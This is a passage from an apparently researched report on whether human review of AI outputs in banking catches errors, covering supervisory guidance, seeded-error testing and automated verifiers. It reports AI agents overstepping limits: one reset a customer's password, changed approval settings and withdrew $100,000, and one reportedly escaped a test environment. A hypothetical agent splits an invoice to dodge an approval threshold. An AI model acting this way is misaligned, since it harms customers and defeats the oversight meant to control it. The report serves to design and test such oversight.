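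Other firms have had similar failures. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against Community Federal Savings Bank, whose automated triage closed a very high percentage of alerts, including some that needed further review. Another law firm, Troutman, reports a $125 million penalty on a broker-dealer that did not monitor more than 50,000 foreign currency wires worth over $10 billion. These cases show that a bank can miss far more suspicious activity before human review than during it. Enforcement orders cover only firms that supervisors caught, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

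Unlike a bank that declines an applicant, a bank that fails to open a case can still find out what it missed. The transactions have already happened, so investigators can examine the records of a sample from below the threshold.

### Investment advice

Investment results are a poor guide to whether the advice was good. Suppose one AI adviser beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and another falls short by 2 points. If both advisers' yearly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the good adviser will beat the market in about 58% of years and the bad one in about 42%. Even over five years, the bad adviser has roughly a one-in-three chance of beating the market overall, which would give its client reason to be satisfied with bad advice.

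Some errors in investment advice are easy to check. Suppose an AI assistant gives a fund's annual charge as 0.1%, but the fund's fact sheet lists it as 1%. On £10,000 invested for 20 years, growing 5% a year before fees, the difference is about £4,100. Anyone can find this error by reading the fact sheet, which takes a minute. It is much harder to judge from any document whether the fund suits the client or whether its past returns will continue.

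Firms that use language models for research tend to concentrate on errors they can check for. One professional interviewed by Evite and colleagues described automated checks that an answer comes from the source documents. These can catch an invented figure but will pass a faithful summary of an outdated report. Another, who works for a research house, said a client who received an inaccurate answer would never use the tool again. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues make that plausible, but only for inaccuracies the client notices.

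There is less experimental evidence on reliance for investment than for lending. In the studies where people judged faces, used cars and mazes, researchers could score the answers immediately. A realistic test of investment advice would have to separate bad advice from bad luck, which might take years. Until someone runs such a test well, claims about how readily investors follow wrong AI advice rest mostly on analogy with other tasks.

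### Customers who let an AI agent use their accounts

Some customers now let an AI agent make payments for them. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that several American banks have warned customers about the possible losses. In a November email, Ally Bank said that agents could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions. Citi told customers that they could be liable for an assistant's errors, and Chase said it might be unable to reverse transactions customers had authorised.

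These warnings don't settle who pays. Black Enterprise notes that they do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, which may cover some unauthorised electronic transactions. But Jones Walker points out that the rules on unauthorised consumer transactions, such as Regulation E, were written without considering that anything other than a person might carry out the transaction. A payment is therefore hard to classify when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the customer authorised the agent but not the payment.

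Customers who bore the loss would have a strong incentive to check, unlike the loan officer who loses almost nothing when she wrongly declines someone, but they would be no better at checking. If an agent makes 60 payments a month and gets one in 600 wrong, a customer who has to approve every payment will see a bad request about once every ten months. By then she will probably be approving them without reading them. If she reviews her statement afterwards instead, she may find the error, but the money will already have gone.

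A spending limit may protect the customer better, because it reduces the loss from an error that nobody catches. But the agent must not be able to change the limit. Jones Walker cites a case in which an agent reset a customer's password, changed the transfer approval settings and withdrew $100,000 without the customer's full consent. JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo are among the banks blocking outside agents, but these are hard to detect because they often run in browsers stripped of identifying information and may imitate human typing and clicking. A bank that can't tell an agent from its customer would have to apply the limit to both.

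## What financial supervisors ask of human review

A spending limit reduces the damage from a payment that nobody checks, but supervisors still expect a person to do some checking for most lending and fraud decisions. They increasingly distinguish meaningful review from nominal review, in which an employee approves outputs without the means or the motive to reject them. They have been less clear about how a bank should show which kind it has.

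### What a reviewer needs

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked for comments on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft set of 12 practices for firms that use AI. The tenth practice concerns human oversight, which the FSB regards as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

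The OCC gave its bank examiners a similar list in November. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate what a system does and to reject, change or halt it.

The loan officer would do badly on both lists. She has the authority to override the score and probably knows how to read a loan file. But nothing in the file would reveal an outdated pattern in the model, and with two minutes per application she has time to check only about three of every 30 files. In the earlier example, her personal incentive to catch a wrongful decline was worth 2.5p.

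The FSB's three conditions don't include time, unless it counts as part of ability, and the OCC's four don't include incentive. A bank could meet the OCC's conditions by giving the officer ten minutes per file, but she might still accept every doubtful score if the bank investigates only the overrides that turn out badly.

The FSB suggests preventing automation bias by rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. The maze and greenhouse gas experiments suggest that rewards probably help only with errors people can recognise. A bonus might persuade the officer to open the payslip, but it wouldn't help her see the outdated pattern.

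To address automation bias, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the builder of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The builder must also enable them to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. It originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

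Awareness is a weak remedy, since some students in the cockpit and life-support experiments followed wrong advice despite warnings. The duty to support overseers could help the loan officer more if it meant giving her enough time.

### When a click does not count as a decision

European data protection law gives banks another reason to care whether a review is genuine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank may still make such a decision if, for example, the decision is necessary to enter a contract with the applicant or the applicant explicitly consents. The applicant can then ask for a person to intervene and contest the decision.

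Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee click to approve automated decisions. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and her involvement must be more than a token gesture. Britain has a similar test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

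In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. If a loan officer declines almost everyone who scores below 600, the legally important decision may therefore happen before she opens the file. The court did not say how often a lender can follow the score before this applies, but a bank whose loan officer agrees with the score 99% of the time would find it hard to argue that she makes the decisions.

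When applicants can contest decisions, the bank also learns which decisions are likely to be worth checking. Suppose 2% of all declines are wrong, but 30% of contested declines are. If a check finds half the errors and each error costs the applicant £2,000, checking a random decline is worth £20 on average, and checking a contested one is worth £300. The FSB counts such appeals as a form of human oversight.

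Applicants can contest only what they notice, however, and in the FCA's experiment they noticed incorrect data far more often than faulty logic.

### Review in place of an explanation

Supervisors also look to human review when nobody can fully explain a model. The FSB says that AI used for credit decisions may need to be more explainable than AI used for some kinds of fraud detection, where better predictions may justify a more opaque system. If a firm cannot explain a model well enough because it is too complex or a vendor withholds information, the FSB recommends compensating controls, such as stricter limits on use, more testing, comparison with a rival model and closer human scrutiny of outputs.

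These safeguards catch different errors. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 applications, half from typing mistakes and half from an outdated pattern. If officers catch 40% of the typing mistakes and none of the other errors, 16 errors remain. If closer scrutiny raises that 40% to 80%, 12 remain. Further scrutiny can't reduce the number below 10, because the files contain no sign of the outdated pattern. A rival model trained on more recent loans might expose some of those 10.

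Human review is a poor substitute for an explanation when the error lies in the part of the model that nobody can explain. A supervisor who accepts closer review as a compensating control should at least ask which errors the reviewers can detect.

If compensating controls are not enough, the FSB advises firms to consider a more explainable model, or one that does not use AI, even if it performs worse. Switching can still reduce the number of errors left after review. Suppose the opaque model makes 20 errors in 1,000 applications, and 12 remain after close scrutiny. A simpler model makes 25, but officers can recognise and correct 15 of them, leaving 10, ignoring false alarms. A bank that tested the two models without their reviewers would choose the opaque one because it makes fewer errors on its own.

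The FSB describes a large international bank that postponed a machine learning model it had developed for its trading business and kept its simpler existing model. Tests showed that the new model did not consistently beat the existing one, and its training data did not represent the conditions in which the bank would use it. Its complexity also made it harder to assess.

### When an AI agent must ask for approval

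An AI agent can carry out a series of actions before anyone sees the result. The FSB's draft distinguished "human-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a person approves every decision, from "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which a person intervenes periodically or when necessary. It suggested requiring human approval for agents' payments above a certain value and restricting these agents' direct access to payment systems.

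In one of the FSB's examples, a person stepped in when the AI's reported confidence in its output was low. Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objected that the practice on oversight lacked an essential criterion, independence from the system. If review depends on the system's own confidence, a reviewer may never see an error made with high confidence.

The credit model with calibrated confidence scores gave low scores to 100 self-employed applicants, who accounted for 11 of its 20 errors. If only those 100 files go to an officer, she cannot catch the other nine errors, however carefully she reads. The bank could also send her 100 of the remaining 900 files at random. These would contain only one error on average, but over several months the bank would learn something about how often the model is wrong when its confidence is high.

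The FSB published its final text on 15 October. In it, the FSB now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story. The draft had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, so the change is mainly one of emphasis. CNA reports that several incidents had made policymakers more worried about AI systems evading safeguards. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

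A trigger based on payment size does not depend on the agent's confidence, which partly answers Shankar S's objection. But it has to cover the different ways an agent might complete the task. Suppose payments above £10,000 need approval, and a customer tells an agent to pay a £45,000 invoice by the evening. The agent could make five payments of £9,000 without asking anyone. A limit on the total paid to one recipient in a day would prevent this.

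The FSB's draft also suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text drops this and warns that agents "do not reason like humans", as CNA reports, and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

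Dropping the comparison between agents and employees was sensible. An employee who split an invoice into five payments would probably know she was avoiding her manager's approval, and might expect to lose her job for it, whereas an agent might do the same because it was the quickest way to follow the instruction. A manager also learns something about an employee from her past work, but he may learn little from an agent's good record once somebody gives the agent a new tool.

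### The American risk tiers

American bank supervisors have split the subject between two documents. The first, known as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing model risk. SR 11-7 had asked for "effective challenge" by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* dates the replacement to 17 April 2026.

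The OCC expects the April guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies said in the OCC's bulletin that they planned to request information about how banks use these systems.

The OCC announced the second document, the examiner framework, on 4 November in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework uses "super intelligence" to cover the technologies that federal agencies previously called AI, along with their promise and potential (OCC, 2026). PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) traces the term to an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September.

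The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, while the April guidance still covers conventional models. In an American bank, a traditional credit score would therefore fall mainly under the guidance, and an AI-written summary of the same applicant's finances mainly under the framework. A loan officer might read both the score and the summary within her two minutes.

*OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out the four tiers into which the OCC sorts uses of AI.

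| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Acts with partial or full autonomy; large effects that are hard to reverse | Payment agent; real-time credit decisions; releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
| High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting; handling money-laundering alerts |
| Moderate | Supports a reversible decision that a person must approve; limited sensitive data | Summarising documents for credit memos |
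| Low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

A system's tier depends mainly on the harm it could do, so a simple program that can start payments may rank above a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or assign fixed controls to each tier. Another factor is explainability, which according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) includes whether a bank can trace an output to a legally sufficient reason, such as one it could give in a notice to a declined applicant.

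Human review is also one of the factors, so a bank could argue that a system belongs in a lower tier because an employee must approve each output. If she approves everything, the system is as dangerous as it would be without her, but the bank may apply weaker controls. The OCC seems to have anticipated this problem. Crowell & Moring say that banks may need to substantiate the oversight on which their risk assessments rely, and should not let the human role shrink to "a nominal click".

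A bank does not break any rule merely by departing from the OCC's framework. The framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new supervisory expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Crowell & Moring add that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

Examiners can also formally require a bank to fix only certain problems. Since 2 November, the OCC has been able to issue a "matter requiring attention" only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. These limits could exclude much of the harm that nominal review does to applicants.

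Suppose a lender makes two million decisions a year and careless review lets through wrongful declines in 1% of them. If each of those 20,000 errors costs the lender £400 in lost profit and the applicant £2,000, the lender loses £8 million and the applicants lose £40 million. A large bank could easily absorb the £8 million, so an examiner might have to show that the declines broke the law, for instance by discriminating against women.

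Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, including how banks organise human review. The Daily Record (2026) reports that supervisors also ask about "kill switches" for shutting systems down and about who has the authority to intervene. As of June, the agencies were using these discussions mainly to gather facts and had not required any specific practices.

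### Who asks for proof

Banking supervisors in Europe have mostly relied on existing rules. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking law, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Britain's FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing duties, including the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm's business. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk require independent validation of banks' models, but deal much less with the employee who acts on a score.

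In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they answer for. The second request is more relevant to the loan officer, because a manager could hardly get that assurance without knowing whether the officer's review catches errors.

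| Source of the expectation | What the reviewer needs | Evidence that review works | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Ability, authority and incentive | Firms assess their overseers and investigate constant approval | Voluntary |
| OCC framework | Expertise, information, authority and capacity | Records of approvals and interventions can help | Not binding on banks |
| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support | No detection rate that reviewers must reach | Binding once the duties apply |
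| EU data protection law | Authority and competence to change the decision | The bank must be able to show that it complies | Binding |
| UK financial regulators | No separate list for reviewers of AI | No specific test of reviewers | General duties are binding |

The FSB comes closest to asking for proof that human review works, though its advice is voluntary. It recommends that firms assess whether their overseers are effective, track overrides and look for patterns in them. For AI agents, it suggests investigating people who consistently approve recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping.

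Approval records alone are weak evidence of how well someone reviews a model's outputs. If a model is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of its outputs. Someone who approves everything will have an approval rate only two percentage points higher, and someone who rejects 2% at random will have the same rate. To tell these reviewers apart, the bank has to know which outputs were wrong.

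### The case against detailed rules

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, responded to the FSB's draft in July by arguing that the final report should remain "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" and that authorities should not turn the report's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks.

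The FSB had already said that it was not setting an international standard. But Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence supervisors anyway, so GFMA's concern is reasonable. Examiners can start to ask routinely about a voluntary example, and every bank can then end up following it because it expects the question.

The research on checking gives GFMA's argument some support. If a supervisor required loan officers to open the payslip before accepting a score, the bank could easily record that they had opened it. But they might not take in its contents, as happened with some students in the life-support experiments. The rule would add work to every file and might catch few errors. It would also become pointless if the next version of the model took incomes directly from bank statements.

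But general principles also have a serious weakness. Almost any arrangement can be called "appropriate and effective" oversight until someone measures its effect, and the bank judging what is appropriate also wants to save staff time. A supervisor could avoid both problems by asking for evidence of how many errors reviewers catch while letting the bank choose the method of review. Gathering this evidence would still be a burden, especially for small lenders, so it makes most sense to ask for it only when a bank cites human review as a reason to accept a risky or opaque model.

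### Whether human review only moves the blame

A more fundamental objection is that requiring human review gives the bank someone to blame without reducing errors. Naito borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" from Madeleine Clare Elish, whose *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) drew on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Elish argued that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

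Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. A bank uses a similar justification if it accepts a model with a 2% error rate because it expects officers to catch half the errors.

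IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that reviewers can also compound a system's errors, and that the value of human review depends on choosing the right person and defining the task. For example, a reviewer who reverses every decision she finds suspicious can add more errors than she removes.

Despite these objections, human review can help. The business lenders studied by Costello and colleagues did better when they could adjust a model's assessment. Green himself proposed that agencies justify their use of an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and that the public then be able to review the justification and evidence. A bank's supervisor could ask for the same evidence before accepting human review as a safeguard.

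Supervisors partly address Elish's concern by holding the firm responsible whatever its employees do. The FSB says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, and the OCC says that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. But a bank that pays a fine can still discipline the officer whose name is on the file. Britain's rules for senior managers may offer better protection, since they can place responsibility on someone with the power to change the two-minute limit. That manager still needs a way to find out whether the limit is causing errors, which approval records alone won't show.

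## How to test a model and its users together

A bank that relies on human review needs to know how many wrong decisions get past its reviewers. It cannot learn this from approval records, so it has to give reviewers cases with known errors and count how many errors they catch.

### Why trust and model tests are not enough

Something is evidence that a model is reliable only if it would be less likely to appear if the model were unreliable. Staff trust often fails this standard. Suppose one bank's model is wrong on 2% of applications and another's is wrong on 8%, and all the extra errors come from outdated patterns that leave no sign in the file. Officers at both banks will notice about the same number of mistakes and will probably trust their models equally, so a survey of their trust would not show which model was better.

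Testing each model alone would show the difference between the two banks, but not how many errors remain once officers act on the output. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues studied this in face recognition (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 2026). They took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and collected their false matches, which are pairs of photographs of different people that the software judged to show the same person. Each of 801 untrained people then judged twelve pairs of faces from one of the algorithms. People missed fewer than 10% of the false matches that passed only at a looser security setting, but more than 20% of those that passed at a strict one. At the strict setting, they missed nearly twice as many of one algorithm's false matches as of another's.

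The strict setting was still safer overall, because it let through about a hundredth as many false matches. But an assurer who knew only the four algorithms' accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one. The participants never saw the algorithms' verdicts, so their misses reflect how convincing the errors looked, and reviewers who defer to a verdict might miss more.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar example involving AI agents, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

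### Counting the errors that remain

The number of wrong decisions after review depends on three rates. The model is wrong on a share *p* of applications, reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors, and they wrongly reverse a share *f* of the correct outputs. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is then

*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The first part counts the model's errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors that reviewers introduce.

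Suppose the credit model is wrong on 2% of applications. The bank seeds its officers' ordinary files with 100 known errors, and the officers catch 60. The 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 50% to 69%. If the seeded errors resemble the real ones, the officers miss about 40% of the model's errors, so 2% × 0.4 = 0.8% of applications still have a model error after review. That confidence interval implies a range of roughly 0.6% to 1%, and the 2% is also an estimate.

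*Keeping an Eye on AI* points out that oversight depends on effective intervention as well as the ability to detect errors. The bank should therefore count a seeded error as caught only if the final decision is right. An officer who notices a suspicious income figure but still declines the applicant has not corrected the error.

The average can hide large differences between groups of applicants. As in earlier examples, suppose the model is wrong on 1% of salaried applicants and 11% of self-employed ones. The bank seeds errors in the same proportions as the model makes them.

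| Applicants | Files | Model errors | Seeded errors caught | Model errors left | Share of files still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 900 | 9 | 36 of 45 | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| Self-employed | 100 | 11 | 24 of 55 | 6.2 | 6.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 60 of 100 | 8 | 0.8% |

A self-employed applicant is about 30 times as likely as a salaried one to be left with a wrong decision. The average also depends on which errors the bank seeds. If the bank had seeded errors in 90 salaried files and 10 self-employed ones, to match its mix of applicants instead of the mix of the model's errors, officers would have caught about 76 of the 100. The bank would then have estimated that only 0.5% of files were still wrong.

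Gan and Gan (2026) warn in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a seeded test measures detection only for the kinds of error it includes. If half the model's real errors come from outdated patterns that no officer could see, the 60% detection rate applies only to the other half, and 1.4% of files would still be wrong, not 0.8%.

### Errors that reviewers introduce

If the officers also reverse 1% of the correct outputs, they turn about 10 right decisions in 1,000 applications into wrong ones. Adding the 8 errors they miss gives 18 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the files. If they reversed more than about 1.2% of correct outputs, review would do more harm than good, assuming both kinds of error are equally harmful. If officers only query outputs, and a colleague settles each query correctly, *f* is zero and a false alarm only wastes time.

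A small test cannot measure *f* precisely enough to show whether the review is useful or harmful. If officers wrongly reverse 4 of 400 correct outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.5%, which includes the break-even point. The bank would need about 8,000 correct outputs to show that a measured rate of 1% was below that point. It can get most of this evidence from ordinary work, because every wrongful reversal appears in the list of overrides. Specialists could re-examine the 175 or so reversals in 8,000 applications without checking the other applications.

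Gan and Gan recommend a measure called *d′* ("d-prime") to tell whether reviewers have become more accurate or just more suspicious. It equals *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1% give a *d′* of 2.58. Suppose a stern memo raises detection to 75% and false alarms to 3%. The new *d′* is 2.56, so reviewers are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If they reverse every output they reject, wrong decisions rise from 18 in 1,000 to 34.

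### How many seeded errors a claim needs

A bank might want to claim that its officers catch more than 90% of some serious kind of error. If their true detection rate were exactly 90%, they would catch 29 seeded errors in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Catching all 29 therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. If they miss one, the bank needs 46 seeded errors to support the claim at the same confidence level.

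Good reviewers will often fail this test. A team that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Repeating the test until the team passes would make a pass weak evidence, because a team that catches exactly 90% of errors has about an even chance of passing at least once in 15 attempts. The bank should fix the size of the test in advance and report every attempt.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

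Suppose a different model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 applications, and two reviewers each override 50 of its outputs, a rate of 5%. The first overrides exactly the 50 wrong outputs, so every final decision is right. The second chooses 50 at random. She catches two or three errors, misses the other 47 or 48, and reverses about as many correct outputs. About 95 final decisions are then wrong, nearly twice as many as without her review.

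*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI-written software, suggests comparing a reviewer's override rate with the model's measured error rate. This would expose a reviewer who never overrides anything, but both reviewers in this example would look perfect because their override rates match the model's error rate. The paper also suggests tracking how many seeded errors a reviewer catches. In this example, one reviewer would catch all of them and the other about 5%.

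### Running the test

The bank first has to decide what counts as an error, since a default alone does not prove that the recommendation was wrong. For errors that an officer could find in the file, the bank could compare the model's recommendation with the one the model would have made from the correct facts. Someone with plenty of time should check the answers in advance, because a careful officer who caught a mistake in a supposedly correct file would look wrong.

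The bank then chooses errors to seed that vary in severity and visibility. A mistyped income that pushes a good applicant below the pass mark matters more than one that moves a score from 700 to 690. Some errors should be visible on the screen, while others should require the officer to open a payslip or compare two documents. Separate results for each group of errors are more useful than one average, because officers might catch nearly all the trivial errors and few of the serious ones. Seeding errors that leave no sign in the file is pointless, so the assurer should assume that officers catch none of these and look for them in other ways.

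Officers should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which files are seeded. Airports similarly project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, and many countries require this. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found problems with realism in 24% of the images they sampled. A bank could make the same mistake by giving its seeded files odd reference numbers or suspiciously tidy bank statements, which officers would learn to recognise instead of the errors.

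Seeded errors should also be rare. Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test with many seeded errors would overstate the share they catch in normal work. The lender with 40 officers, who together review 40,000 applications a week, could add 100 seeded files in one week and raise the share of errors only from 2% to about 2.2%. At two minutes each, the extra files would take little more than three hours in total. Each officer would see only two or three seeded errors, so the test would measure the team's detection rate but not any individual's. A lender with one officer would need about 40 weeks to run the same test at the same rate.

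No real customer should receive a wrong decision because of the test. The safest seeded file is an invented application, or an anonymised copy of an old one, that cannot trigger a letter, a payment or an entry on anyone's credit record. If the bank has to alter a live recommendation, it should hold the decision until someone restores the correct recommendation. The bank should also keep seeded files out of the data it uses to retrain the model.

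If the bank has several layers of checks, it should seed errors before the first layer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which deals with AI developers, proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. It also proposes timing each stage from an AI agent's action to the alert, the review and the repair. Timing matters for payments because catching fraud an hour after the money has left may not help the customer.

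The bank should repeat the test after every significant model update. The new version may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to see, as with the strict settings in the face recognition study. Suppose an update halves the credit model's error rate from 2% to 1%, but officers now catch only 20% of the errors instead of 60%. The share of files still wrong after review stays at 0.8%, although a test of the model alone would show a large improvement.

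Reviewers' performance can also change while the model stays the same. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study that measured how often doctors found precancerous growths when working without AI. They found them in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort might explain part of the fall, but the result is still a good reason to retest reviewers regularly.

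### Comparing people, the model and both

A seeded test measures how many errors reviewers catch, but not whether the bank would do better with the model alone or people alone. To compare these options with using both together, the bank could take past applications whose correct answers it has established and randomly assign each one to some officers who see the model's score and others who don't. The bank would also record the model's own recommendation. No officer should see the same file twice.

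People working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two would alone, although people often assume the combination will do better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations, even though people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. The shortfall was largest, at 0.54, where the AI was better than the person. Where the person was better, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.46.

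Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

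This result is uncomfortable for the bank, because its model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 applications and an officer alone is wrong on 60. In the credit example, officers using the model make 18 wrong decisions, two fewer than the model alone, but only because they reverse very few of its correct outputs. The experiments measured average performance, but a bank might reasonably accept a few more small errors if reviewers caught the most harmful ones.

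Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, which gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human audits, so some of the data may be wrong. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 results are more relevant to a credit score.

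The newer analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but it cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. A bank could try a similar division, with officers verifying the income and debts in a file and the model calculating the risk. If testing shows that the model alone does better than the current arrangement, the bank should redesign the review or stop counting it as a safeguard.

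### Checks that do not depend on the user

Some checks work even if the officer accepts every model output. The most direct is to have a specialist thoroughly investigate a sample of finished decisions. If 0.8% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about four errors, and finding four would give a 95% interval for the error rate of roughly 0.3% to 2%. The estimate is imprecise, but it includes kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. Finding errors that show up only in later repayments requires outcome data, including data on applicants the bank would normally decline.

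Devin (2026), an independent practitioner who works on this kind of evidence, argues in *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation* that a firm should also be able to reconstruct why it relied on a particular output. For high-volume decisions, he would accept reconstructing a sample and any cases that customers challenge. He makes a fair point that a vendor's certificate doesn't show why a bank declined a particular applicant. But a well-documented decision can still be wrong. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, tested a system that made AI answers about company filings easier to trace to their sources. Its answers were no more accurate than those from a simpler search method.

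Specialists can use a challenger model, which scores the same applications independently, to find cases where the two models disagree, but this will miss errors that both models share. Recalculation is cheaper but catches fewer kinds of error. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 190 wrong answers by AI agents to questions about company finances. Only two were errors of arithmetic or accounting, while 145 involved missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. For example, one agent, asked how important a division was to the machinery maker Caterpillar, divided the division's revenue by the wrong total and got 19.1% instead of 17.5%. Repeating the calculation with the same numbers would have produced the same wrong answer.

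### Automated verifiers and false assurance

Guan and colleagues also built a verifier that compares an AI's financial claims with the underlying evidence, using fixed rules for sources, dates, units and formulas. It can accept a claim, reject it or abstain. They tested it on 357 answers, including the 190 wrong ones, alongside a language model that simply judged whether each answer was right.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted (of 190) | Correct answers accepted (of 167) | Correct answers rejected |
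|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 120 | 155 | 12 |
| FinVerify | 21 | 69 | 65 |

FinVerify let through far fewer errors than the judge but accepted less than half of the correct answers. If it performed this way on a model that was wrong on 2% of outputs, it would clear about 407 of every 1,000, including two wrong ones, and leave 593 for people to check. The comparison favours FinVerify, because its designers based its rules on the same 190 errors and gave it access to filing tables that the judge did not have.

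The verifier did much better where it could compare answers with figures that companies had filed with the SEC in machine-readable form, accepting only one of 96 wrong numerical answers. A bank could probably check an income against a payslip in much the same way, but no record shows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan he never received.

A weak verifier can do harm if people trust its approval. Suppose the bank adds a judge that accepts 63% of wrong outputs, as the language model did, and shows officers a green tick on everything it accepts. Of the model's 20 errors, about 13 get a tick. If officers still catch 60% of those, about five remain, down from eight without the judge. But if the tick reassures officers and they catch only 20%, about ten remain. The judge makes matters worse if officers catch fewer than about 37% of the ticked errors.

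How many errors a verifier catches also depends on how much checking it does. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A bank that cuts lookups to save money may still give outputs the same green tick while its reviewer misses most of the errors.

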